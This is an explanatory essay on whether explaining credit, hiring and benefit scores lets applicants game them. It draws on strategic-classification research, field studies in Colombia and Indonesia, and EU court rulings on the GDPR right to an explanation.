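# When Explaining a Score Lets People Game It: Transparency and the Validity of Credit, Hiring and Admission Tests

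## Scores, proxies and what an explanation reveals

Lenders, employers and schools often use scores to help them decide on applicants. A score represents how likely a person is to repay a loan, do a job well or finish a course. A scoring rule, which can be anything from a short table of points to a large machine-learning model, calculates the score from the applicant's data. Applicants who get a bad score usually want to know why. Decision-makers often explain only part of the score, partly because people who know how the rule works can raise their scores without becoming better borrowers, employees or students. If enough applicants do this, the score predicts the outcome the decision-maker cares about less accurately.

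A German consumer whom the courts call OQ got such a partial answer after a lender refused her a loan. The lender had received unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that sells credit scores. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but would not disclose which elements went into the calculation or how much each one weighed, according to the later judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, reports that the score was 85.96, a number that is close to useless to her on its own.

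SCHUFA cited trade secrecy when it withheld details of its formula from OQ. In February 2018 it gave the public a different reason, after two campaign groups asked consumers to donate their SCHUFA records so that volunteers could reconstruct the formula. The company replied that anyone who wants to publish the formula is abetting abuse and fraud, and asked who would want the details of a proven method except somebody out to manipulate their own score. The trade magazine bank und markt's *Wer die Scoreformel offenlegen will, leistet Vorschub für Missbrauch und Betrug* (2018) reprints the statement. OQ had another motive, since she wanted to remove entries she believed were false.

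Companies tend to defend secret scoring formulas both as trade secrets to be kept from competitors and as a safeguard against gaming by applicants. These are separate arguments, and the second would apply just as well to a public agency with no competitors. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, are suspicious of both, because secrecy also hides a decision-maker's own careless or self-serving choices. SCHUFA has since introduced a new score and published its criteria, but *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), from vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, records continuing complaints about transparency. It also notes that SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany.

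### Proxies and predictive validity

A lender cannot observe in advance whether a loan will be repaid, so it uses proxies, which are measurable features that have been associated with repayment in the past. SCHUFA lists previous payment defaults and credit utilisation among its data types, and assigns each person to a statistical group of people who had similar data in the past. Other proxies are much less directly related to repayment. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes "digital credit" products in developing countries that compute a credit score from how people use their mobile phones.

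Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 600 points, adds 40 for a record without missed payments, subtracts 1 for each percent of the credit limit in use, and adds 5 for each year since the applicant opened a first account. It lends to anyone with 620 or more. These features are only proxies for repayment. Someone who uses 80 percent of their limit may be getting closer to default, or may just have made a single large purchase.

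Testing whether the proxies work requires waiting for outcomes and comparing them with the scores. A score's predictive validity (psychologists say criterion-related validity) is how well it predicts the later outcome. The usual measure is a correlation called the validity coefficient, which is 0 when scores and outcomes have no linear relation and 1 when they fall exactly on a rising straight line.

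If scores and outcomes follow a joint bell curve, an applicant who scores in the upper half has about a 60 percent chance of ending up in the upper half on the outcome when the validity coefficient is 0.3, and about a 67 percent chance when it is 0.5, compared with 50 percent by chance alone. Squaring the coefficient gives the share of the variation in outcomes that goes along with variation in scores, which at 0.3 is only 9 percent. That figure understates the test's usefulness to anyone who picks from a large pool, since applicants one standard deviation above average on the score will end up, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above average on the outcome, and this adds up over thousands of hires. For a single applicant, though, a validity of 0.3 leaves the outcome largely uncertain. In credit, the outcome is often just whether the borrower repays, so lenders tend instead to report the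 chance that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter.

Decision-makers normally see outcomes only for the applicants they accepted, which tends to lower the coefficient, so a low value among people already hired does not by itself show that the test is bad. The coefficient also describes how applicants behaved at the time of data collection. Björkegren and colleagues point out that standard methods assume a stable relation between behaviour and outcome, and that this assumption tends to fail once a rule is in use and people have a reason to change their behaviour.

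### Gaming, improvement and error correction

Only some of the changes that people make in response to a rule harm it. Gaming means changing the rule's inputs in ways that make an applicant look better qualified than they are. A borrower can open a second credit card so that the same debt takes up a smaller share of their total limit. A job seeker can rewrite a résumé to suit the program that screens it, and a university applicant can take a course that drills the format of the entrance test and little else.

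Improvement raises the score by raising the qualification, as when a borrower pays down debt or a job seeker learns the skill their résumé mentions. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a student who studies harder to pass the admission threshold as becoming a better candidate rather than gaming the score.

Error correction brings the score into line with the applicant's qualification without changing the qualification itself. Sometimes the error is in the data. *Weltverbrauchertag 2014* (2014), a press release from the data protection commissioner of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, describes a woman whose car loan initially fell through because SCHUFA had supplied incorrect information. The same thing happens in admissions when a school enters the wrong grade on a transcript. The error can also be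 in the scoring rule. Cofone and Strandburg mention a CV-screening program developed by Amazon that systematically disadvantaged women. A woman who found out which lines of her CV lowered her score and removed them would technically have been manipulating her features, but her score would have become more accurate.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) formally distinguishes gaming from improvement by what happens to the true outcome when an applicant changes a feature. The change is gaming if it affects only the prediction, and improvement if the outcome also gets better. The paper's running example is a software company that counts applicants' contributions to open-source projects. Contributions may simply reflect the skill programmers already have, in which case an applicant who makes more of them to please the company gains no skill.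 Or contributing may build skill, in which case the same behavior is improvement. The company's records of past applicants will often fit either explanation.

This makes the distinction harder to apply than it sounds. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) gives a similar example from car insurance. A discount for drivers who take a safety course may reward people who were already careful, or it may make careless people safer. The insurer gains from publicizing the discount only in the second case. Sorting features into causes and mere signs is not enough either. Miller and colleagues show that a rule that uses only a sign can still bring about improvement, if changing the underlying cause along with the sign is easier for the applicant than faking the sign alone. An exam works like this when learning the material is easier than cheating. The woman with the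 edited CV would not call her edits gaming, and Miller and colleagues concede that the word usually reflects the decision-maker's point of view.

Two well-known laws describe the damage that gaming does. The economist Charles Goodhart stated his at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, about central banks whose monetary targets stopped working once the banks adopted them. Goodhart (2006) repeats the law's wording that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he recalls that he meant it as a humorous, throwaway line. Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell stated at about the same time, is that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" act on the indicator, and the more it distorts the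 process it is meant to monitor.

For a score, the regularity in Goodhart's law is the correlation between proxy and outcome, so the law predicts that validity will fall. Campbell's law adds a second kind of harm, to the activity being measured. In one of his examples, a scheme in Texarkana paid private contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. This made the scores meaningless and took up time that should have gone to proper lessons. Both laws describe tendencies, so there can be exceptions. If the safety course really does make people drive better, the insurer's rule will keep predicting accidents however many drivers enrol because of it.

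### What each kind of explanation gives away

How much an applicant can do, for good or ill, depends on what the decision-maker tells her. Take an applicant to the made-up lender who has never missed a payment, owes €1,600 on a card with a €2,000 limit and opened her first account two years ago. She scores 600 plus 40, minus 80, plus 10, which is 570, and the lender refuses her. It could explain the refusal in any of these ways:

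| Kind of explanation | What the lender tells her |
|---|---|
| List of factors | We look at missed payments, the share of your credit limit in use and the length of your credit history. |
| Principal reasons | You use too much of your credit limit, and your credit history is too short. |
| Feature weights for one case | No missed payments: +40. Limit in use: −80. Length of history: +10. |
| Counterfactual explanation | If you had been using 30 percent of your limit, we would have lent to you. |
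| Full disclosure | The whole rule, with the starting value, the points and the cutoff of 620. |

An applicant who knows only the factors can check that the lender has the right data on each, and not much more. In 2022 SCHUFA named its factors but kept the formula secret, officially to prevent manipulation, according to Basic Thinking's *Score-Simulator* (2022). According to Blasek (2025), people who asked as late as 2025 were told roughly what the method was, such as "logistic regression", but not which items counted and with what weight. Moukabary (2018), in *Transparente Scoring-Formeln haben wenig Nutzen für den Verbraucher*, doubts that the weights would be of much use to consumers who already know the factors. He runs a company that gives people access to their credit data, so he has an interest in the data mattering more than the formula. His argument also seems hasty, because an applicant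 who doesn't know the weights cannot tell whether to pay off her card or wait for her account to age.

US credit law requires lenders to state their principal reasons, which narrow down what she would have to change but not how much. The reasons also help her dispute errors. If she has had an account for twenty years, she can see at once from the second reason that there has been a mistake.

She can see what matters most from the weights for her own case. vzbv wants German law to require credit agencies to disclose nearly the same thing, the strength and direction of each feature's influence on a person's score. With a rule as simple as this one, she can also work out the effect of a change, since 80 points for 80 percent of the limit means one point for each percent. In a model whose features interact, the weights may hold only near her present position and shift once she changes something.

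A counterfactual explanation reveals less of the rule than the weights do, but it is easier to act on because it gives the applicant a target. It gives her recourse, meaning the ability to turn the refusal into an acceptance. She can repay €1,000, which brings her utilisation to 30 percent. She can also take out a second card with a limit of €3,400, which brings it just under 30 percent while she still owes the same amount. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) uses the link between the number of cards and utilisation to show how changing one feature changes another. The lender's explanation helps her equally with both plans.

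Under full disclosure, an applicant can compare every way of raising her score and pick the easiest, and so can people who have not applied yet. In an experiment in Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues paid participants if an app guessed from their phone use that they were, say, high earners. When participants learned the details of the decision rule, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23 percent on average. The setting favours a large effect, because making more calls does not raise anyone's income, so nearly every response was bound to be gaming. Cofone and Strandburg stress that disclosure does this sort of harm only when several conditions hold: the proxy is loose, the applicant can change the feature and has more to gain than lose by doing so, and the change leaves her true eligibility as it was. Publishing the weight on age, for example, does not help applicants game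 the score, because they cannot change their age.

Keeping the rule secret does not stop applicants from trying to game it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) assumes that they will manipulate their features even when they have to guess the rule. They can also pool what they know. The made-up rule has four unknown numbers, so four applicants with suitably different records could work it out exactly by comparing their scores. The volunteers who collected SCHUFA records in 2018 were trying to do the same with a much more complicated formula.

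### What applicants and the public want an explanation for

People want explanations for different purposes, and an explanation that serves one purpose may not serve another. The simplest purpose is to understand the decision. A recital in the EU's data protection regulation, which mentions recruiting without human intervention and automatic refusals of online credit, refers to a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". A person who only wants to see that a refusal was not arbitrary may be satisfied with the principal reasons.

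Contesting a decision requires more information. The woman with the failed car loan received an overview of the data used in her score, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2014 that SCHUFA did not have to tell her the weights or the comparison groups. With the data alone she could show that an entry was wrong, but not how much it had hurt her or that the rule treated people like her badly.

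An applicant who wants to improve needs to know what to change and by how much. A counterfactual explanation provides this. She has little use for the weights on things she cannot change. Of the reasons for wanting an explanation, this one is also the closest to gaming, as the example of the second credit card shows.

Public oversight requires different information, because the public wants to know how the rule treats everybody. Amazon discovered that its program marked women down by testing it, and no letter to a single applicant would have shown this. Cofone and Strandburg propose that decision-makers disclose error rates for each group. They argue that this poses no gaming risk, because an applicant can't learn how to change her score from how often the rule is wrong about people like her. An auditor who needs more detail can examine the rule's weights without showing them to applicants.

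## How an explanation leads to gaming and lowers validity

An explanation affects a score when the applicant learns something about the rule from it, decides that changing her features would be worthwhile, and changes them. Any of these steps can fail, and people who disagree about the dangers of explanations often disagree about how easily that happens.

### What an applicant does with an explanation

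Computer scientists call the study of this chain strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) provides the standard model and begins with a finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. If a school selected pupils on this basis, parents would soon buy books that nobody reads.

In the model, the decision-maker moves first and publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects an applicant on the basis of her features x. The applicant knows the rule. She can change her features to some other set x′, at a cost that depends on where she starts and where she ends up, and she picks the x′ that maximises

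benefit(f(x′)) − cost(x, x′).

An applicant whom the rule already accepts does not change her features, since keeping them costs nothing. An applicant whom it rejects looks for the lowest-cost set of features that it would accept, and adopts them if the cost is less than what acceptance is worth to her. If the two are equal, Hardt and colleagues assume that she does not change. In the book example, the cost of going from 50 books to 100 is the price of 50 books.

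The model counts a decision as correct if it is the right one for the applicant's original features. This is a strong assumption because it means nothing an applicant does can make her better qualified, so every change counts as gaming. Miller and colleagues and others have since extended the model to include changes that improve an applicant's qualifications.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on two features, a and b, with the rule 0.6a + 0.4b, and accepts anyone who reaches 60. Applicants cannot change a, but they can raise b. Each extra point of b takes 1 unit of money, time or effort, and approval is worth 20 units. An applicant with a = 50 and b = 60 scores 30 + 24 = 54, so the lender turns her down. She is 6 points short, and each point of b adds 0.4 to her score, so she needs 15 more points of b. Getting them would take 15 units and gain her 20.

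Before the lender explains anything, she doesn't know this. She may suspect that b counts without knowing how much it counts or how far she is from the cutoff. If she thinks that 15 more points have an even chance of getting her in, her expected gain is only 10 units, less than the price, and she leaves b alone. Trying is worthwhile only if she is more than 75 percent sure it will work. Once the lender tells her that 15 more points of b would have been enough, she buys them, because the explanation has removed the risk of paying for nothing, even though the price is the same.

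Applicants also form beliefs about the scoring rule without the lender's help, and an explanation adds less where they can already guess the rule well. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* models applicants who respond to a weighted average of past rules, and mentions that universities often publish their past cutoffs. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people named qualifying for a larger loan among their top five reasons for saving money in digital accounts.

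The counterfactual explanation told one applicant about her own case. If the lender publishes the whole rule, everyone can do the same calculation. Spending 20 units raises b by 20 points, which adds 8 points to the score. Everyone who scored from 52 to 60 can now get in, as long as b's maximum allows the increase. (An applicant at exactly 52 would spend as much as she gains, so in the model of Hardt and colleagues she would not bother.) Someone with a score of 51 would need 22.5 more points of b, and gives up.

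In practice, the two kinds of explanation can have similar effects. If an applicant knows that she scored 54, that the cutoff is 60, and that 15 more points of b would have closed the gap, she can divide 6 by 15 to get the weight on b, 0.4. If she posts the weight online, every refused applicant who knows their own score can work out how much b to buy, just as if the lender had published the rule.

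Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, their validity is 0.50, and buying points of b does nothing for repayment. Before disclosure, the lender accepts half of the applicants, and their later outcomes are on average 0.40 standard deviations better than those of the whole pool. After disclosure, it accepts 79 percent, and the advantage shrinks to 0.18 because the newly accepted applicants are below average.

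The validity coefficient, however, drops only from 0.50 to 0.49, because everyone who buys points ends up at exactly 60 and the order of the other applicants doesn't change. The lender could undo most of the damage by raising the cutoff to 68, but applicants who were good enough all along would then have to pay for points too. The higher cutoff works this well only because all applicants face the same price for b and value the loan equally.

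### Why uneven gaming does the harm

Gaming makes a score less predictive when it raises some applicants' scores more than others'. If it raised every score by the same 8 points, the ranking and the validity coefficient would stay the same, because adding a constant to every score does not affect a correlation.

Write S for the score an applicant would have had without gaming and m for the points she adds by gaming, so that the lender sees S + m. Suppose a higher score always pays, perhaps through a lower interest rate, so that people have a reason to game wherever they start. Suppose also that m is uncorrelated with both S and the outcome. Then gaming leaves the covariance between score and outcome as it was, but the variance of the score grows from Var(S) to Var(S) + Var(m). A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so validity falls from r to

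r / √(1 + Var(m)/Var(S)).

If the variance of m is 0.44 times the variance of S, the square root of 1 + 0.44 is 1.2, and dividing a validity of 0.50 by 1.2 lowers it to about 0.42. The square of the validity is the share of the variation in outcomes that the score accounts for, which falls from 25 percent to about 17 percent.

The formula does not include the average rise in scores. Suppose again that scores have a standard deviation of 10, and that a trick adds 8 points for anyone who uses it. If half of the applicants use it, Var(m) is 16 and validity falls from 0.50 to 0.46. If one in ten uses it, validity is 0.49. It is also 0.49 if nine in ten use it, because Var(m) is the same in both cases. (A fall to 0.42 would take a trick worth about 13 points, used by half.) So a trick that leaks to half of the applicants damages validity more than one that everybody knows. This is some reason,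 though not a decisive one, to publish a rule rather than let it leak. Cofone and Strandburg count the time and effort that people waste on gaming as a separate social cost, and that waste is greatest when everybody does it.

Gains vary partly because some people know more about the rule than others, but they would vary even if everyone knew it, since some people can change a feature more easily than others. In the classic theory of signalling, good applicants can always raise a signal more easily than bad ones, so a high value reliably points to a good applicant. *Muddled Information*, by the economists Alexander Frankel and Navin Kartik, shows, as Björkegren and colleagues summarise it, that this is no longer true when applicants also differ in how easily they can manipulate the signal and the decision-maker cannot see those differences. An applicant with b = 75 could then be a good borrower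 who never tried to influence her score, or a poor one who could easily raise b. The lender cannot tell the two apart from b, so the feature carries less information than it used to.

The formula assumes that m is unrelated to the outcome, but in reality the two will often be related. If worse borrowers game somewhat more, so that m has a correlation of −0.2 with the outcome, validity falls from 0.50 to about 0.31. With a correlation of +0.2, it rises to about 0.53. Both figures keep the variance ratio at 0.44 and m uncorrelated with S. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, manipulation also sometimes improved predictions, because it revealed something about people that the other data had missed.

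It is hard to say in general whether people who game a score are more or less likely to repay. People just below a cutoff have more reason to game than people safely above it, which tends to lower validity. But if gaming costs money and people with money are more likely to repay, gaming could leave validity intact or even raise it. The score would then increasingly reward being well off, and a lender that watched only its validity coefficient would not notice.

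### When disclosure causes harmful gaming

Lawyers have asked when a fear of gaming can justify secrecy. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that gaming is harmful only if four conditions hold: the proxies are weak, applicants can change the relevant features enough, the changes are worth making even after counting any others that must go with them, and the changes don't improve true eligibility. If any condition fails, Cofone and Strandburg would discount the argument for secrecy. Even if all four hold, they think disclosure may be right, because its benefits can outweigh the harm from some gaming.

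The lender with the cutoff of 60 seems to meet the condition about weak proxies. A validity of 0.50 leaves three quarters of the variation in outcomes unexplained, so there is plenty of room for an applicant to look better than she is. But that figure describes the score as a whole, and the condition depends on how closely b is tied to repayment. Cofone and Strandburg compare two ways a software company could screen job applicants. It could look at who subscribes to computer magazines, which anyone can do in five minutes, or at grades in software engineering courses. Applicants who hadn't learned the material would have to fake good grades, and the employer can check with the university.

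Applicants can change b but not a. The lender could therefore tell them that a counts for more than b, or explain how it measures a, without helping them game the score. Gaming becomes easier when applicants know the weight on b and how far they are from the cutoff. The risk of gaming therefore does not justify a lender's claim that it cannot reveal anything about its rule.

The change is worth the cost for the applicant with 54 but not for the one with 51. If each point of b cost 2 units instead of 1, only people above 56 would find it worthwhile. Real rules often require several changes at once, which raises the cost. Björkegren and colleagues measured such costs in their Kenyan experiment by paying people to change one kind of phone use at a time, such as making more outgoing calls in a week. Outgoing calls and texts cost less to manipulate than incoming ones. A simple average, such as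 the mean length of a call, was easier to shift than a measure of how much the length varied.

We can't tell from the arithmetic whether buying b improves the applicant's true eligibility, because b is unspecified. Her score rises by 6 points whether she opens a second credit card or pays off debt. Some real behaviour is hard to classify even when the feature is known. The East Africans who save money to qualify for a bigger loan do end up with savings, which may well help them repay it.

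Disclosure can help even when applicants game the disclosed feature. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models a firm that hires on two features, one that makes people productive and one that is only correlated with talent. Once the firm publishes its rule, less talented applicants copy the second feature, and talented applicants can only stand out by investing more in the first. The firm may then hire better employees than it would under secrecy. This requires that the productive feature matter enough, and that either talented applicants have a sufficient cost advantage in it or both groups invest in it. The model is therefore better evidence that disclosure can help than that it usually will.

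All four conditions are matters of degree, and Cofone and Strandburg set no thresholds for "weak" or "sufficiently". The conditions are most useful for dismissing bad arguments for secrecy. For a feature like b, which some applicants can change with moderate difficulty, the lender can mainly use them to identify what it would have to measure.

### Two poverty scores

Governments that hand out benefits face the same problem as lenders, and two of them have provided large field studies. In countries where many people work informally and pay no income tax, officials cannot look up who is poor, so they send interviewers door to door to ask about housing, possessions and family members, and calculate a score from the answers. Unlike loan applicants, these households want to look worse off than they are.

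*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examines what happened in Colombia after local officials learned the formula. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Indonesia, where the formula stayed secret but households could see which questions the government asked.

| | Colombia | Indonesia |
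|---|---|---|
| Study | Camacho and Conover | Banerjee and colleagues |
| What people learned | Municipal officials received the formula some time after July 1997 | Households saw the questions, but not the formula |
| Data | Records of about 18 million people in urban areas, 1994 to 2003 | A census of 25 million households in 2015, followed by surveys of about 300,000 households each in 2016 and 2017 |
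| Comparison | Scores before and after the release | Provinces with and without certain questions, chosen at random |
| Main result | A sharp jump in the number of people at the cutoff from 1998 on | Fewer households reported a flat-screen television in 2016, but television sales did not fall |

The Colombian score ran from 0 for the poorest to 100, and urban families with 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. From 1998 on, far more people scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew until 2003. To check whether the population had changed, Camacho and Conover calculated the same score from household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had nothing to gain from a low score. They found no jump at 47 in those scores. The formula doesn't produce a jump either, because the billions of possible combinations of answers spread smoothly across the cutoff.

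They also searched the records for batches of families in the same town and month with almost identical answers. They found about 415,000 people in such batches. Of these, 97 percent were below the cutoff, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with roughly 45,000 people on a single day. These people lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions.

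Such batches suggest that officials, rather than families, lowered the scores. The recorded scores mostly match what the formula gives for the recorded answers, so whoever lowered them usually changed the answers rather than typing in a new total. Knowing the formula makes this much easier. Camacho and Conover suspect local politicians who wanted votes. Consistent with this, the jump was larger where mayoral elections were closer, but only in the six months before an election. They roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7 percent of the country's health and social security budget.

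The timing fits the release of the formula well but doesn't prove that the release caused all of this. Every municipality could get the formula, so there was no comparison group without it. Public understanding of how to get benefits was also changing. In the first years, many Colombians thought that an interview was enough, and politicians could please them by holding lots of interviews before an election. As people learned that they needed a low score, politicians had a new reason to lower scores. Camacho and Conover also acknowledge that some people whose scores fell may have been truly in need. If so, the false answers corrected errors in the rule, as with the woman who edited her CV.

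In Indonesia, the government let Banerjee and colleagues vary two questions in its census across all 34 provinces. Households in some provinces had to say whether they owned a flat-screen television, and those in the others how many rooms they had. The second question was about either SIM cards or the type of toilet. The government had held meetings in every village to explain that the census would decide who got benefits, so households had good reason to think that their answers counted. The formula did not use the new questions, but only a small group of officials knew this.

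About six months later, a separate national survey asked everyone about all four items. In the provinces where the census had asked about televisions, the share of households that reported owning one was 1.7 percentage points lower, a drop of 15 percent, since only about 11 percent of households had one. A year later the difference had disappeared. The other three questions had no detectable effect on what people reported.

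Banerjee and colleagues then checked the answers against shop sales. A real 15 percent fall in ownership over six months would have required sales to drop by 61 percent, but the data rule out a drop of more than about 4 percent. Nearly all the missing televisions must therefore have been in people's homes. SIM card figures also show no clear change, although they are less precise.

The model of strategic classification would predict this. A household that goes without a television gives up something it wants for years, in return for a somewhat better chance of benefits after the next census. Telling an interviewer that there is no television requires almost no sacrifice. Households also seem to have had some idea which lie would help. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that if the formula had included the new questions, hiding a television would have raised the chance of benefits by 12 percentage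 points for many owners, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. Televisions are also easy to hide, whereas an interviewer who walks through the house can count the rooms.

The experiment does not show how many people lied in the census. Only some provinces were asked about televisions in it, so there were no answers from other provinces to compare theirs with, and answers to the later survey did not affect anyone's benefits. The finding of little distortion is about what people buy, so it is less reassuring for a government that relies on what people say.

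The two studies can't establish that disclosing the questions is safe and disclosing the formula is dangerous. That may be true, but the studies also differ in who could change the answers, which probably matters as much. In Colombia, the people who learned the formula could enter whatever answers they liked for thousands of families at a time, whereas Indonesian households could only misreport their own possessions in an interview. If Colombia had published its formula to households while keeping officials away from the records, the result might have been much milder.

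All the studies found that the records changed, with little sign that people's lives did. Neither government could easily check the answers, and most of what the researchers found was false data. This conflicts with a claim in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*. Cofone and Strandburg expect false data to be a minor problem, because decision-makers can verify what applicants tell them or get it from someone else, and they see changed behaviour as the main threat. Lenders are in a better position than the two governments because a borrower cannot normally edit her own file at a credit agency. To game the score, she has to change what she does with her money, which is harder than lying. Job applicants write their own résumés, so an employer who takes them at face value is closer to the position of the Colombian government.

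## What the right to an explanation requires

Decision-makers who worry about gaming cannot always tell applicants less, because the law often sets a minimum they must disclose. In the European Union, most of that minimum comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to companies and public bodies since 2018.

### How credit scores came under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. On explanations, Article 15(1)(h) entitles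 her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision, and about its significance and expected consequences.

SCHUFA calculates credit scores, but lenders decide whom to lend to. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ had no claim to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at her score. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C‑634/21), the CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The scoring company then owes the explanation.

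The proviso excludes some decisions. A lender may still fall outside Article 22 if it treats the score as one consideration among many and gives an employee real discretion. A recruiter who looks at a computer's ranking of candidates and then makes up her own mind may also fall outside it.

### The dispute over whether the right exists

For years legal scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR grants a right to an explanation. Goodman and Flaxman (2017), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, expected that it would. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They pointed out that the words "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in recital 71. Recitals are the GDPR's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but creates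 no duties by itself. Legislators had discussed putting such a right in the binding text but left it out.

Wachter and colleagues also argued from timing. Article 15(1)(h) uses the same words as two other articles, which require companies to inform people when they collect the data. At that point there is no decision to explain, so they concluded that the words can only mean a general description of how the system works. They called the right to this description a right to be informed.

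Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, thought that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it, so it must at least let her use her other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also doubted that a general description of a system can be separated so neatly from an explanation of a specific decision. In the earlier example of a made-up lender, anyone with the full description of the system and the applicant's data can work out that she scored 570, and why.

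### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled most of what the right to an explanation requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic of the check. D&B went to court, claiming that it did not have to tell her anything more because of a trade secret.

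Oddly, the score D&B had already given CK suggested very good credit standing, and the company added only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found that D&B had broken the law, either by explaining too little or by not properly justifying why it withheld more. That decision became final, and the City Council of Vienna was supposed to enforce it. The council instead decided that D&B had done enough, although the company had provided no further information since the ruling. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine what D&B had to hand over.

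The expert's list included CK's personal data (date of birth, address, sex and so on), the mathematical formula, the value that D&B had given her on each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check D&B's account. This comes close to full disclosure. An outsider with other people's scores and the data behind them could also test guesses about any part of the formula that D&B left out.

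The Court of Justice instead requires a company to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The word "actually" matters in CK's case because D&B's account indicated good credit, while the assessment that the phone company received indicated bad credit. The Court held that if the two really differed, D&B must explain the difference. A company could hardly meet this standard by naming its statistical method, as SCHUFA still did with some people in 2025.

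A company must explain its calculation, however complex, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. Handing over the algorithm is therefore not enough, and the GDPR does not necessarily require it.

This reasoning depends on the formula being complicated. The made-up lender's rule fits in a sentence or two, and a refused applicant would probably find it easier to follow than most explanations of it. Such a lender could not justify withholding its points and cutoff by saying that nobody would understand them, though this doesn't mean it must publish them.

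On the scholarly dispute, the Court found that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result in the person's own case. Its reasoning is close to that of Selbst and Powles. The information is mainly meant to let people give their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons. The Court used recital 71 only to interpret the binding article, which answers the objection that a recital cannot create a right. How much detail an explanation needs, the question that matters most for gaming, is still open.

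### What would have changed the result

The Court gave one hint about how detailed an explanation must be. For profiling like D&B's, it wrote, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent "a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not use the term. Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, had proposed that companies could offer such explanations without revealing the inner workings of their models.

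The applicant to the made-up lender was 50 points short, and would have got her loan if she had been using 30 percent of her credit limit instead of 80. She could also reach 30 percent by opening a second card, so the explanation the Court suggests is one of the most useful for gaming. The judgment does not discuss this, and nothing in it indicates that anybody raised the issue.

The number of variations the lender describes also matters. Suppose it adds that a credit history of twelve years, rather than two, would also have been enough. Either change alone supplies the missing 50 points, so ten years of history are worth as much as 50 percentage points of utilisation. The applicant can work out that a year of history counts as much as five percentage points of utilisation, although the lender has told her neither weight. This would be harder with a model whose features interact.

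Contesting a decision may require much less. If an applicant disputes a default in her record, the most useful variation to describe is the same record without that default. She then learns whether winning the dispute would change the result, but little that would help her game the score unless she can get true entries deleted. The Court did not specify which variations a company has to describe, so a company that fears gaming could choose ones that are hard to fake. It could also choose useless ones, for instance by telling a 25-year-old that she would have passed at 45. National courts will have to decide whether that counts as meaningful.

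### Trade secrecy and gaming are different grounds

D&B based its defence on trade secrecy. Under recital 63 of the GDPR, access to personal data should not harm trade secrets, but this must not lead to "a refusal to provide all information". The Court held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The Court found this law incompatible with the GDPR because a member state cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

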